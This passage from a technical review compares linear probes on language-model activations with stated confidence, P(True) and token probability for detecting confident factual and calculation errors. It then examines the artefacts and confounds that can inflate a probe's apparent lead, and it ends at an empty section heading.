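In the invented set, 12% of the answers are confident and false, so collecting 500 of them would take about 4,200 questions. For a model that gives such answers only 5% of the time, it would take 10,000.

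## Results of direct comparisons

Wang's study of financial questions has enough confident errors for a fairly precise comparison. On FinQA, the larger of its two question sets, the tests included 329, 861 and 1,137 confident errors from three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Most other comparisons don't single out confident answers, and several compare the probe with something other than stated confidence. In their results, the probe does anywhere from much better to clearly worse than the alternative.

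### Confident errors about company filings

Financial analysts wrote the roughly 6,100 FinQA questions about extracts from the filings of large American companies. The model has to find one to three figures in the text and table, then calculate a change, a ratio or a share. The smaller set, TAT-QA, has shorter questions about tables in annual reports, and more of them require only copying a figure.

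The models reason in writing and finish with a number. A program marks the number correct if it is within 2% of the reference answer, allowing for different units, such as 0.12 for 12%. Some of these allowances are debatable, because the right unit depends on the filing. When Wang counted all debatable answers as wrong, the probe's lead on FinQA barely changed for two models and grew for the third.

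An answer counted as confident if it agreed with all eight resamples. On FinQA, 82% of Qwen3-8B's answers met this test, but only 36% of Llama-3.1-8B's did. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

The probe competed with four output-level scores: three versions of token probability, and P(True). Wang also trained a classifier to combine all four, using the same labelled answers as the probe. The AUROCs on confident answers were:

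| Questions and model | Best single output score | Four scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer | Lead over best single score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
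| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

On FinQA the probe performed clearly better. It led the trained combination by 0.11 to 0.16, so access to labels doesn't explain the difference. Under a looser definition of confidence, with six of eight answers agreeing, the lead was still 0.11 to 0.13. On TAT-QA the probe scored higher in all three models, but two of them had too few confident errors to rule out chance.

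Some of the FinQA lead comes from selecting unanimous answers. Over all FinQA answers, the probe led the trained combination by 0.08 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama. On TAT-QA, the two were statistically indistinguishable over all answers, and the combination was ahead on the answers that weren't unanimous. Self-consistency reached 0.82 over all of Llama's FinQA answers, compared with 0.76 for the probe, but it can't rank the unanimous ones.

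Even so, the probe seems to capture information that the output scores lack. After Wang removed from the probe's score everything that a linear combination of the confidence measures could predict, the remainder still correlated with correctness on FinQA, at 0.23 to 0.38.

Much of this signal was present before the model began its answer. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers. Including the answer raised the score by 0.04 for two models and by almost nothing for Llama. The prompt probe must rely on the question and filing alone, perhaps by detecting the kinds of calculation that the model tends to get wrong.

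Wang never asked the models to state a confidence, so the study doesn't show whether a requested rating from 0 to 100 would have given users a better or worse warning than P(True) did.

### Which confident errors the probe caught

The FinQA data include the correct calculation for each question, so Wang could sort the errors with a program. Suppose revenue fell from $200 million to $180 million and the question asks for the percentage change. The right answer is −10%. An answer of 10% has the wrong sign, and −1% has the wrong scale. Using the right figures but dividing by 180 instead of 200 is a calculation error, and using the revenue for another year is a selection error.

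Each AUROC measures how well a signal separates one type of error from confident correct answers. The ranges below cover the three models, except that the AUROCs in the last two rows exclude Llama, which made too few of those errors.

| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Probe | Output scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
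| Sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Abstention | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe detected calculation and selection errors about equally well. Its lead over the output scores was larger on calculation errors because those scores did little better than guessing on them. The probe's success on calculation errors is somewhat surprising, since Bhatnagar and colleagues expected their own detector to miss errors caused by faulty reasoning. A model that applies the wrong formula every time will give the same answer every time, so agreement and token probability are of little use for detecting the error. The probe may still detect that the calculation is a difficult kind.

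The last row contains replies saying, for example, that the filing doesn't provide the figure. The program graded these as wrong, but they are abstentions, not confident hallucinations. Both signals detected them easily, and if the probe had only learned to spot refusals, these replies could have inflated its lead. When Wang removed them, the probe's leads on FinQA became 0.161, 0.156 and 0.120, each within about 0.01 of the original.

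### Errors caught with a fixed amount of review

A company that has people check some of its model's answers needs to know which ones to check. Wang ranked all the FinQA answers by each signal and measured what share of the errors were among the most suspicious 20%. Checking a random 20% of answers would catch 20% of the errors.

| Model | All errors: P(True) | All errors: combined | All errors: probe | Confident errors: P(True) | Confident errors: combined | Confident errors: probe |
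|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | 45% | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 38% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% | 44% | 22% | 22% | 33% |

About 300 of every 1,000 Qwen answers are wrong. Reviewers who checked 200 of those 1,000 answers would find about 135 errors by following the probe, 110 by following P(True) and 60 by choosing at random. The probe's gain over P(True) was 7.5 percentage points for Qwen (interval 3.4 to 11.6) and 12.0 points for Gemma (interval 7.6 to 16.6).

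For Llama, the probe only matched the trained combination overall. The probe caught far more of the confident errors, but those make up just 5% of Llama's answers, and the combination caught more of the errors Llama made less consistently. A probe is therefore most useful for a model that often repeats its mistakes.

The probe's advantage was similar for other shares of answers reviewed. For Qwen, the probe caught 27% of all errors in the top 10% of answers and 58% in the top 30%, while P(True) caught 22% and 50%. On TAT-QA, the gains from reviewing 20% of answers ranged from 0 to 7 points, but the intervals extended about 12 points either way, so this is weak evidence of an advantage.

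Wang also tried splitting the budget between answers with low output scores and answers that the probe flagged. With a 20% budget, this added between 0.4 and 1.8 points to the probe's result, which could be chance. Ranking by the probe alone is simpler and almost as good.

Among confident answers, the ones the probe rates most suspicious are usually wrong. For Qwen, 79% of the top 5% were wrong, compared with 23% of all confident answers. That 5% contained 17% of the confident errors. Checking the top 30% would find 60% of the errors, but fewer than half of the answers checked would be wrong.

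P(True) also costs more to run than the probe, because the model has to read the filing, question and answer again.

### Comparisons with a number the model states

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut et al., 2024) compared trained probes with several other estimates of factual confidence, including stated confidence. Probes were the most reliable, but they required labelled training data and access to the model's weights. Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons on newer models.

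*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The prompt told each model to think about its confidence and end with an answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. The researchers collected ten replies to each question in four sets of 1,000 factual questions. They trained a linear probe on about 10,000 replies to a separate set of TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the activations at the last token before the final answer, when the reasoning is complete.

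For Qwen3-14B, the expected calibration errors were:

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Recalibration can close the first of these gaps. When Xi and colleagues corrected the stated scores using labelled TriviaQA answers, the error on new TriviaQA questions fell to 0.013, slightly below the probe's. The same correction worked much less well on the three harder sets, where it left an average error of 0.274. The probe had also learned only from TriviaQA, but its calibration carried over better to those sets, with an average error of about 0.06.

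The difference in ranking is better evidence, because recalibration can't remove it. In Qwen, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.85 over the four sets, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence. In Ministral, the averages were 0.82 and 0.64. SimpleQA Verified was the hardest set, and on it Ministral's probe reached only 0.63, compared with 0.53 for the model's stated confidence.

Two details of the design complicate the comparison. Some replies, including 28% of Qwen's on NQ-open, had no readable score, and Xi and colleagues evaluated each signal only on the replies that had a score for it. The probe also reads activations produced after the model has reasoned about its own confidence, so it may use some of the same reasoning that produces the stated confidence.

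The probe was much weaker at comparing replies to the same question. When some of a model's ten replies were right and some wrong, the probe's AUROC within the question was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Choosing the reply with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common answer. Like Wang's probe on the prompt, this one seems mainly to detect questions that the model tends to get wrong. It can still warn a user who sees only one answer, but it gives little help in choosing between two answers to the same question, such as 1847 and 1852.

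Xi and colleagues didn't restrict their main comparison to confident answers, but they came close in another test. They trained a new probe for multiple-choice questions and asked Qwen3-14B each question with the options in four different orders. The probe again beat stated confidence over all answers, by 0.86 to 0.73. But when the model chose the same wrong option every time, average confidence stayed high by every measure, between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe's average was 0.67.

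They conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions. An average score can't fully establish this, because the probe might score correct answers much higher. But an answer scored as 67% likely to be right would pass most thresholds a developer might choose. Wang's probe did better on errors that a model repeated, perhaps because many of them were miscalculations from figures the model was given rather than false facts it had learned in training.

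### A benchmark across many tasks

*OpenHalDet* compares stated confidence with probes on 17 datasets, which cover question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks. Its supervised probes include the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced, retrained here on 60% of each dataset. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the scores exclude abstentions. The AUROCs for question answering and mathematics were:

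| Model | Questions: stated | Questions: P(True) | Questions: probe | Maths: stated | Maths: P(True) | Maths: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

This probe beat stated confidence for all four models on all eight kinds of task. Its lead ranged from 0.01, for Qwen3-14B on code, to 0.39, for Llama-3.1-8B on tasks that required calling the right software tool.

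P(True), which asks the model for a true-or-false judgement and reads the output probabilities, did much better than the model's stated number. It tied with the probe on questions for Qwen3-14B and beat it on mathematics for both Qwen models. A model's stated number can therefore be a poor guide to its errors even when its output probabilities reveal a good deal about them.

CCS and HaloScope, two methods that read activations but learn without truth labels, did worse than stated confidence on question answering for all four models. The successful probes used both activations and labelled examples, while stated confidence used neither.

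The scoring rules may also put stated confidence at a disadvantage. If a reply contains no readable number, the benchmark assigns it a confidence of 0.5. For a model that usually states 0.9, this ranks the reply among its least confident answers, whether or not the answer is correct. If a small model often ignores the requested format, its AUROC could fall for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

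None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.5, although many are so close that some should have fallen below it by chance. The benchmark may have reversed the scores that ranked answers backwards. If so, a stated-confidence AUROC of 0.51 could originally have been 0.49, which would mean that higher ratings went with slightly more errors.

Wang's probe might have had a larger or smaller lead over a stated number than it had over P(True). P(True) beat the stated number on question answering in every model, which suggests a larger lead. But Wang's models answered from a supplied document, and on OpenHalDet's document-based task, the two Qwen models' stated confidence beat P(True), by 0.64 to 0.57 and by 0.68 to 0.54.

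Kale tested five open models and also found that the probe outperformed a stated percentage on recall, logic and mathematics. In all these comparisons where the probe did better, the stated confidence came from a single prompt that nobody had tuned on labelled data.

### Training a model to state the probe's score

Xi and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to state what the probe reads. Their method has four steps:

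1. The model answers each training question 20 times and states a score each time.
2. The probe scores each reply, and a program writes the probe's score in place of the stated one, including any mention of it in the reasoning.
3. A judge model rejects replies whose wording conflicts with the new number, such as "definitely true" beside a score of 35.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

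In one example, Qwen answered that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85. The correct answer was Glasgow. The probe estimated a 66.5% chance that Qwen's answer was correct, so the confidence in the training text was set to 66. The training text kept the wrong answer because the aim was to teach the model only how confident to be.

After training, the model states the score itself, so users no longer need access to its activations. On the three harder question sets, Qwen's average calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When Xi and colleagues repeated the training without replacing the numbers with the probe's scores, the error fell only to 0.522, so nearly all the improvement came from those scores.

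The ranking improved too. The AUROCs below are averages over the four question sets:

| Model | Stated, before training | Stated, after training on probe scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The trained models give their own answers, so the columns don't describe exactly the same replies. Still, their stated confidence closed most of the gap with the probe. Like the probe, it did poorly on multiple-choice questions that the model consistently got wrong.

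A model can improve about as much without a probe. Xi and colleagues also ran ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the stated score directly on whether the model's answers were right. With ConfTuner, Qwen reached an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the probe. But among replies that also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, 28% gave a final score more than 20 points away from it.

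Before Qwen was trained on labelled answers, its activations contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence didn't reflect. After this training, its stated confidence reflected nearly all the information the linear probe could extract. Much of the probe's advantage over Qwen's ordinary stated confidence therefore came from having labels to learn from. ConfTuner's result comes from a single run on one model, so training may not close the gap in other models.

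Developers who can retrain the model can improve the stated confidence that every user sees. A probe offers a similar improvement with less work for developers who can read the model's activations but don't want to change its behaviour.

### A large lead on misconceptions and a tie elsewhere

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Manifold* that the size of a probe's lead depends heavily on the questions. Their detector, which is related to the difference-of-means probe, checks whether a new answer's activations are closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. It compares them along a few directions chosen to separate the two groups, and performs about as well as a trained linear probe.

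One study compared a probe on the activations of Qwen2-7B with P(True) on four datasets. One of them, TruthfulQA, contains questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. The other three test science, fact-checking and common sense.

| Dataset | P(True) | Detector on activations |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.93 | 0.96 |
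| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

P(True) did very well on the three ordinary datasets without any training, but failed completely on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues report 0.64 elsewhere for P(True) with the same model on TruthfulQA, so the exact lead is uncertain, but it is still about 0.3 if that score is used. They argue that a model may assert a misconception as readily as a fact, so a score based on its output would not reveal the error.

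This result may not contradict that of Xi and colleagues, whose probe gave high scores to consistent errors, because the tests differ. TruthfulQA supplies a right and a wrong answer to each question, and Cho and colleagues used teacher forcing to feed both to the model, so their detector scored prewritten answers, including many that the model would never have given. The questions also target popular misconceptions. A detector trained on some of them could learn what those misconceptions have in common without detecting the model's own uncertainty about an answer.

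Cho and colleagues checked whether the activation-based detector relied on simpler shortcuts. A detector that used only the length of an answer scored 0.54, and the activation-based detector still worked on paraphrases of answers to new questions. These checks make it unlikely that the detector relies on surface form alone, but they don't show that it would catch a misconception the model itself had just asserted. Cho and colleagues leave tests on a model's freely written answers to future work.

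They don't claim a general advantage for activations either. On ordinary questions, a developer who can compute P(True) would gain little from this detector.

### A loss to token probability

*Detection Without Correction* reports the clearest result against probes. It tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions and compared linear probes with a token-probability score adjusted for answer length.

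| Model | Parameters | Probe | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Token probability outperformed the probe in every model with at least 410 million parameters, according to both the paper's text and its results table. The text reports six such models and a largest gap of 0.157, while the table, whose figures are repeated here, shows five models and a largest gap of 0.101.

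The design of the probes may explain much of this. Each was trained on about 400 answers, compared with about 10,000 for Xi and colleagues' probes. Each used activations from one of five positions, from just before the response to its fourth token. Orgad and colleagues reached 0.83 to 0.85 on trivia with models of similar size when they used the exact answer tokens. The grading could also count a correct answer as wrong if it was worded differently.

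The probe did worse even though the table reports it at whichever position and layer worked best. Six of the seven models are old and were not trained to follow instructions, but Qwen2.5-7B was, and its gap was 0.081. For short factual answers, a quickly built probe can clearly be worse than a score that the model produces anyway.

This loss doesn't bear on stated confidence, but it does show that a developer should check token probability before building a probe.

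### Probing a model that didn't write the answer

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has one model, the observer, read a document, a question and another model's response. A linear probe on the observer's activations then estimates whether the response contains anything the document doesn't support. The observer writes nothing, and the method needs no access to the model that wrote the response.

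The probe was trained on 15,090 human-annotated responses and tested on 2,700 others. Six models, including GPT-4, had written the responses, and 35% contained unsupported material. The probe's AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Rathmayr and colleagues then asked each observer directly whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. The AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Among the three Qwen observers it rose with model size, but even the best score was 0.17 below that of the probe on the same observer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.42, slightly worse than chance.

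The gap is large, but the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples, while every observer was asked with the same prompt, which nobody had adjusted for any of them. Rathmayr and colleagues accept that a better prompt might raise the lower scores. A text classifier trained on the same annotations, without the observer's activations, reached 0.86, only 0.03 below the probe. Most of the gap between asking and probing may therefore come from the annotations.

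Differences between the six models that wrote the responses also helped the probe. Unsupported material appeared in 9% of GPT-4's responses and 56% of Mistral-7B's, so a detector could score higher by identifying which kind of model wrote a response. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model's responses separately, the best probe averaged 0.86 and scored 0.81 on GPT-4's.

This study tests whether a document supports a response, not whether a model represents that its own answer may be wrong. The observer model reads both the document and the response, so it can compare them. Its activations don't record how GPT-4 produced the response or what confidence GPT-4 would have stated.

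The observer can still check answers from commercial models whose activations are not available. It may be useful wherever a system answers from supplied documents, but when a model recalls an answer from training, the observer has no document to compare it with.

### Frontier models

None of these studies compares a probe on a frontier model's activations with the model's stated confidence. The results reported here come from models of at most 14 billion parameters. Obeso and colleagues probed a 70-billion-parameter model, but they asked it a yes-or-no question, and that model is also well behind the frontier.

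Outside researchers can't compare probes with stated confidence on commercial models because they can't read the models' activations. The developers have that access and could run the comparison. Wang notes that some companies already use probes to screen the traffic of deployed systems for safety problems.

The results from small models may not hold for larger ones. The stated confidence of Dai and Wang's six large models had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, while most of the smaller models above scored between 0.5 and 0.75. The questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but stated confidence is probably a better detector in larger models. Probes might also improve with scale.

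### The comparisons side by side

Only Wang restricts the main comparison to confident answers, and the baselines in that comparison don't include the model's stated confidence as a number. The studies that do include it score all answers together, so none of them directly tests whether a probe separates true from false among the answers a model says it is sure of.

| Study | Task | Confidence opponent | How "confident" was defined | Result (AUROC) |
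|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, FinQA | Calculations from company filings | Token probability and P(True) | Eight of eight repeats agree | Probe leads by 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Wang, TAT-QA | Questions on annual-report tables | Token probability and P(True) | Eight of eight repeats agree | Probe leads by 0.06 to 0.12, but two of three intervals include zero |
| Xi and colleagues | Short factual questions | Stated score, 1 to 100 | No restriction | Probe leads by 0.85 to 0.74 and by 0.82 to 0.64 |
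| *OpenHalDet* | Eight kinds of task | Stated score, 0 to 1 | No restriction | Supervised probe leads by 0.01 to 0.39 |
| Kale | Recall, logic and mathematics | Stated percentage | No restriction | Probe leads by 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Cho and colleagues, TruthfulQA | Written answers involving misconceptions | P(True) | No restriction | Detector leads by 0.93 to 0.48 |
| Cho and colleagues, other sets | Written answers on science, facts and common sense | P(True) | No restriction | Near tie, from 0.01 behind to 0.03 ahead |
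| *Detection Without Correction* | Trivia | Token probability | No restriction | Probe trails by 0.02 to 0.10 in models from 410 million parameters |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Support in a supplied document | Observer's probability of "Yes" | No restriction | Probe 0.88 to 0.89, asking 0.42 to 0.73 |

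## When a probe's lead is informative

A probe can outscore stated confidence without detecting whether an answer is grounded. It might respond to the style of whoever wrote the answer, a document from its training data, or a kind of question that the model usually gets wrong. Researchers can test for most of these shortcuts, and several have measured how much they raise a probe's AUROC.

### Answers the model didn't write

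Many benchmarks supply a true and a false answer to each question, so researchers can collect labelled activations by teacher forcing, without grading any answers. But the probe may learn differences between the supplied answers that wouldn't exist between the model's own true and false answers.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. (The paper calls these datasets "teacher-forced", a narrower use of the term than usual.) A model that reads both answers can compare them, so a probe could pick out the false one even if the model would not have doubted it without the comparison.

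They estimate that this format raises AUROCs by up to 0.43, but their only direct test found a smaller difference of 0.34. On HaluEval, a dataset in which a GPT-style model wrote the false answers, one of their own probes scored 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The format may not explain all of that drop, because a model's own mistakes can be harder to spot than mistakes made up for a benchmark. Their results also include a difference of 0.43 between a combined detector and the best single one on medical questions, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

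The estimate doesn't apply to every study that uses prewritten answers. Cho and colleagues gave their models one answer at a time, so the true and false versions never appeared together.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built a control that uses no activations and instead compares the wording of the false answer with that of the correct one. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The high scores suggest that wording alone can distinguish false answers from correct ones. But the control needs the correct answer, which no real detector has. Its formula also produces only one number for each pair of answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain how that number ranks the two. A text classifier trained on the same labelled answers as the probe would be a clearer control.

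### Surface cues

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval. Two of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods reached 1.00 on the same dataset, but there are reasons to distrust such scores.

A much cruder signal also did well. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and the entropy of its attention is high when it spreads that attention over many of them. In the first layer, attention entropy alone separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. Simple differences in wording or length could have the same effect, and a first-layer signal can't reflect much processing of what the answer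 means.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of detectors. All five they tested had F1 scores above 0.8 on HaluEval, and the best reached 0.996. The scores were considerably lower on datasets of errors that models made naturally.

Aiersilan's probes also outperformed methods based on repeated sampling by at least 0.37, but those methods could not tell the supplied true answers from the false ones. They measure how much the model's answers vary when it receives only the question. Each question appeared once with a true answer and once with a false one, so both versions should get about the same score, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges this limitation. Stated confidence would have the same problem if researchers asked for it without showing the model the supplied answer.

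A probe can also pick up surface cues in a model's own answers. To measure this, Wang trained the usual probe on activations from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. Because that network had learned nothing from text, it couldn't represent whether an answer was true. The probe still reached 0.625 on questions about company filings.

The way the probe averages its input helps to explain this. At the very start of the network, before the first layer, each token's vector *e* depends only on the token itself. A probe that averages the *T* vectors of an answer computes

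$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot e_t) + b$$

A probe on the tokens' starting vectors gives every token in the vocabulary a fixed score and averages the scores. If the model often gets percentage changes wrong, the probe can improve by treating the percent sign as evidence of an error, regardless of what the model has computed. In Wang's tests, probes on these vectors reached about 0.62 to 0.70. A random network scrambles the vectors but still gives different texts different activations.

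Wang therefore compares the probe's results with the random network's score of 0.63 instead of with chance, 0.5. For the trained Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.786 over all FinQA answers, which is 0.29 above chance but only 0.16 above the random network. The comparison is rough because the random-network test used a pilot set of 800 questions and didn't keep questions about the same document together.

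There is also no random-network score for the confident answers alone. On those answers, the trained combination of token probabilities and P(True) scored between 0.54 and 0.65. If a random network did as well on them as it did overall, the wording of an answer would be about as informative as that combination. Part of the probe's lead could then come from information available to any text classifier.

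Kirin tested text classifiers directly, on logic puzzles that a model solved in writing. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and Kirin kept only solutions that hadn't stated an answer by then. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier based on word counts, given the prompt and the same 48 tokens, scored 0.641. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the same labels, scored 0.770. A larger fine-tuned model scored only 0.552, so beating one weak text classifier isn't enough to show that the activations contain information the text lacks.

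### Leaks between training and test

Splitting questions about the same document between training and test data raised Wang's AUROCs by up to 0.03. Paired answers create a similar risk. If the true answer to a question is in the training data and the false one is in the test data, a probe may recognise the question and reverse the label. Cho and colleagues kept all answers to a question together. Aiersilan balanced the split by label but doesn't mention keeping pairs together. Aiersilan also apparently reports the best of about 30 layers on a test set of only 80 answers.

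The point at which researchers cut a text can also reveal the label. In an earlier test on school mathematics, Kirin cut each solution just before the correct number first appeared, so that the probe couldn't read it. But a solution that never reached the correct number ran on to the final-answer line. So the endpoint depended on whether the model had found the answer, which is nearly what the probe had to predict.

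Kirin's earlier puzzle test avoided that problem by stopping at the final-answer line for every solution. But in 56% of the answers to one set of puzzles, the correct conclusion appeared in the reasoning before that line, so a probe could have been evaluating an existing answer rather than predicting one. This is acceptable for hallucination detection, because the detector is supposed to have access to the answer. It matters only when researchers claim that an error could be detected from the activations in advance.

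### Hard questions and false answers

Difficulty isn't an artefact in the same sense, since hard questions really do produce more errors. But a probe that recognises them may know nothing about the answer in front of it. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| | True answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 10 |
| Hard questions | 50 | 50 |

A probe that gives all hard questions one score and all easy ones a lower score has an AUROC of 0.74. If the model answers a hard question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, the probe gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC within questions is 0.5.

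Kirin ran both kinds of test. Across questions, Kirin compared the probe with token probabilities, then added puzzle features, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, to that baseline. On 1,164 new puzzles, adding the activations to token probabilities alone raised the AUROC by 0.153. Once the baseline included the puzzle features, the gain fell by about two thirds, to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Token probabilities and puzzle features together scored 0.681, almost the same as the activations alone (0.683).

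Question difficulty can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. In such pairs, token probabilities and puzzle features picked out the correct answer only 52% of the time, compared with 74% for the probe, so the probe had found something about the particular solution. That something may have been fairly simple, because in 78% of the pairs the model committed to its wrong answer sooner than to its right one. The probe succeeded in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model was hurrying towards a wrong answer. A word-count classifier did as well as the probe on same-question pairs, so the visible text also showed which answer was wrong.

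The result hasn't yet held up elsewhere. The figure was 53% for the same model on school mathematics and 57% for a related model on the puzzles, and both intervals include 50%. The probe Wang read before the model began its answer and the one Xi and colleagues tested on repeated replies also seemed mainly to detect difficult questions.

A warning that the model tends to get this kind of question wrong is still useful to a user, especially if the model states 95% confidence. But a developer might get the same warning from the length of the question or the number of steps in the calculation. Researchers should add such features to the baseline before they attribute the probe's lead to the activations.

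A test that compares answers within each question needs both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and a model that wrongly says 1847 every time provides only the wrong one. If researchers define confidence as giving the same answer every time a question is repeated, the test excludes all confident errors. They could instead match each confident error with confident correct answers to questions of similar difficulty, measured, for example, by how often other models get them right.

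### Labels from an automatic grader

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) criticises the automatic grading used in much research on hallucination detection. Wang cites it and *PARALLAX* for the point that reported progress depends heavily on how researchers evaluate detectors.

In Kirin's results, the probe's lead over a text classifier depended on the grading rule. The puzzle model often kept writing after it had answered, and the first grading rule used its last stated answer. When Kirin graded the first stated answer instead, the AUROC of the text classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, fell from 0.770 to 0.523, barely better than guessing, while the probe's rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777.

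The limit on answer length had a similar effect on the mathematics problems. When answers were limited to 224 tokens, the grader marked about 61% of them correct. When the limit was 448 tokens, 94% of the answers the grader could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions cut off by the limit, so a probe could have succeeded by predicting which solutions would be long.

Wang checked the program that graded the financial answers by having GPT-5.4-mini grade 120 of them again. The two grades matched for 90% of the answers that the program had marked correct and 93% of those it had marked wrong, and Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of all the labels are wrong. Repeating the comparison with a second grading method is a stronger check. If the probe's lead changes a lot, the probe has partly learned how the grader marks answers.

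### What the labels give the probe

A probe is trained on labels that mark which answers this model got wrong on questions like those in the test, while a model prompted once to state its confidence has no such information.

Comparing probes with methods that read activations without labels shows how much the labels contribute. On HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version of the classifier from Azaria and Mitchell scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. No label-free method that read the same model's activations scored above 0.68. P(True), which also needs no labels, scored 0.60.

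A probe can improve with only a few labels. For GPT-2, a very old and small model, Cho and colleagues raised their detector's AUROC from 0.60 with 5 labelled answers to 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the best probes on TruthfulQA came close to their peak performance with 250 labels. A few hundred labels would also be enough to choose a better confidence prompt, so researchers have little reason to tune only the probe.

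A probe's training labels have to describe what the probe is meant to detect. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on 15,090 responses labelled for document support. These did better than probes trained on far more answers (up to 428,619) that were labelled for correctness and came without documents. The difference was between 0.08 and 0.21 when both kinds of probe used the full activation vectors. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

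Researchers can test what the activations add by training a text-only detector on the same labels. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported responses, includes such a test. A fine-tuned four-billion-parameter judge that reads the document and the response scored between 0.92 and 0.94, 0.055 to 0.090 above the best probe on each task. GPT-5.4-mini, without any training for the task, scored between 0.82 and 0.89, about the same as the probes. So when a document is available, labels can help a detector more than access to activations does.

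### Transfer to new questions

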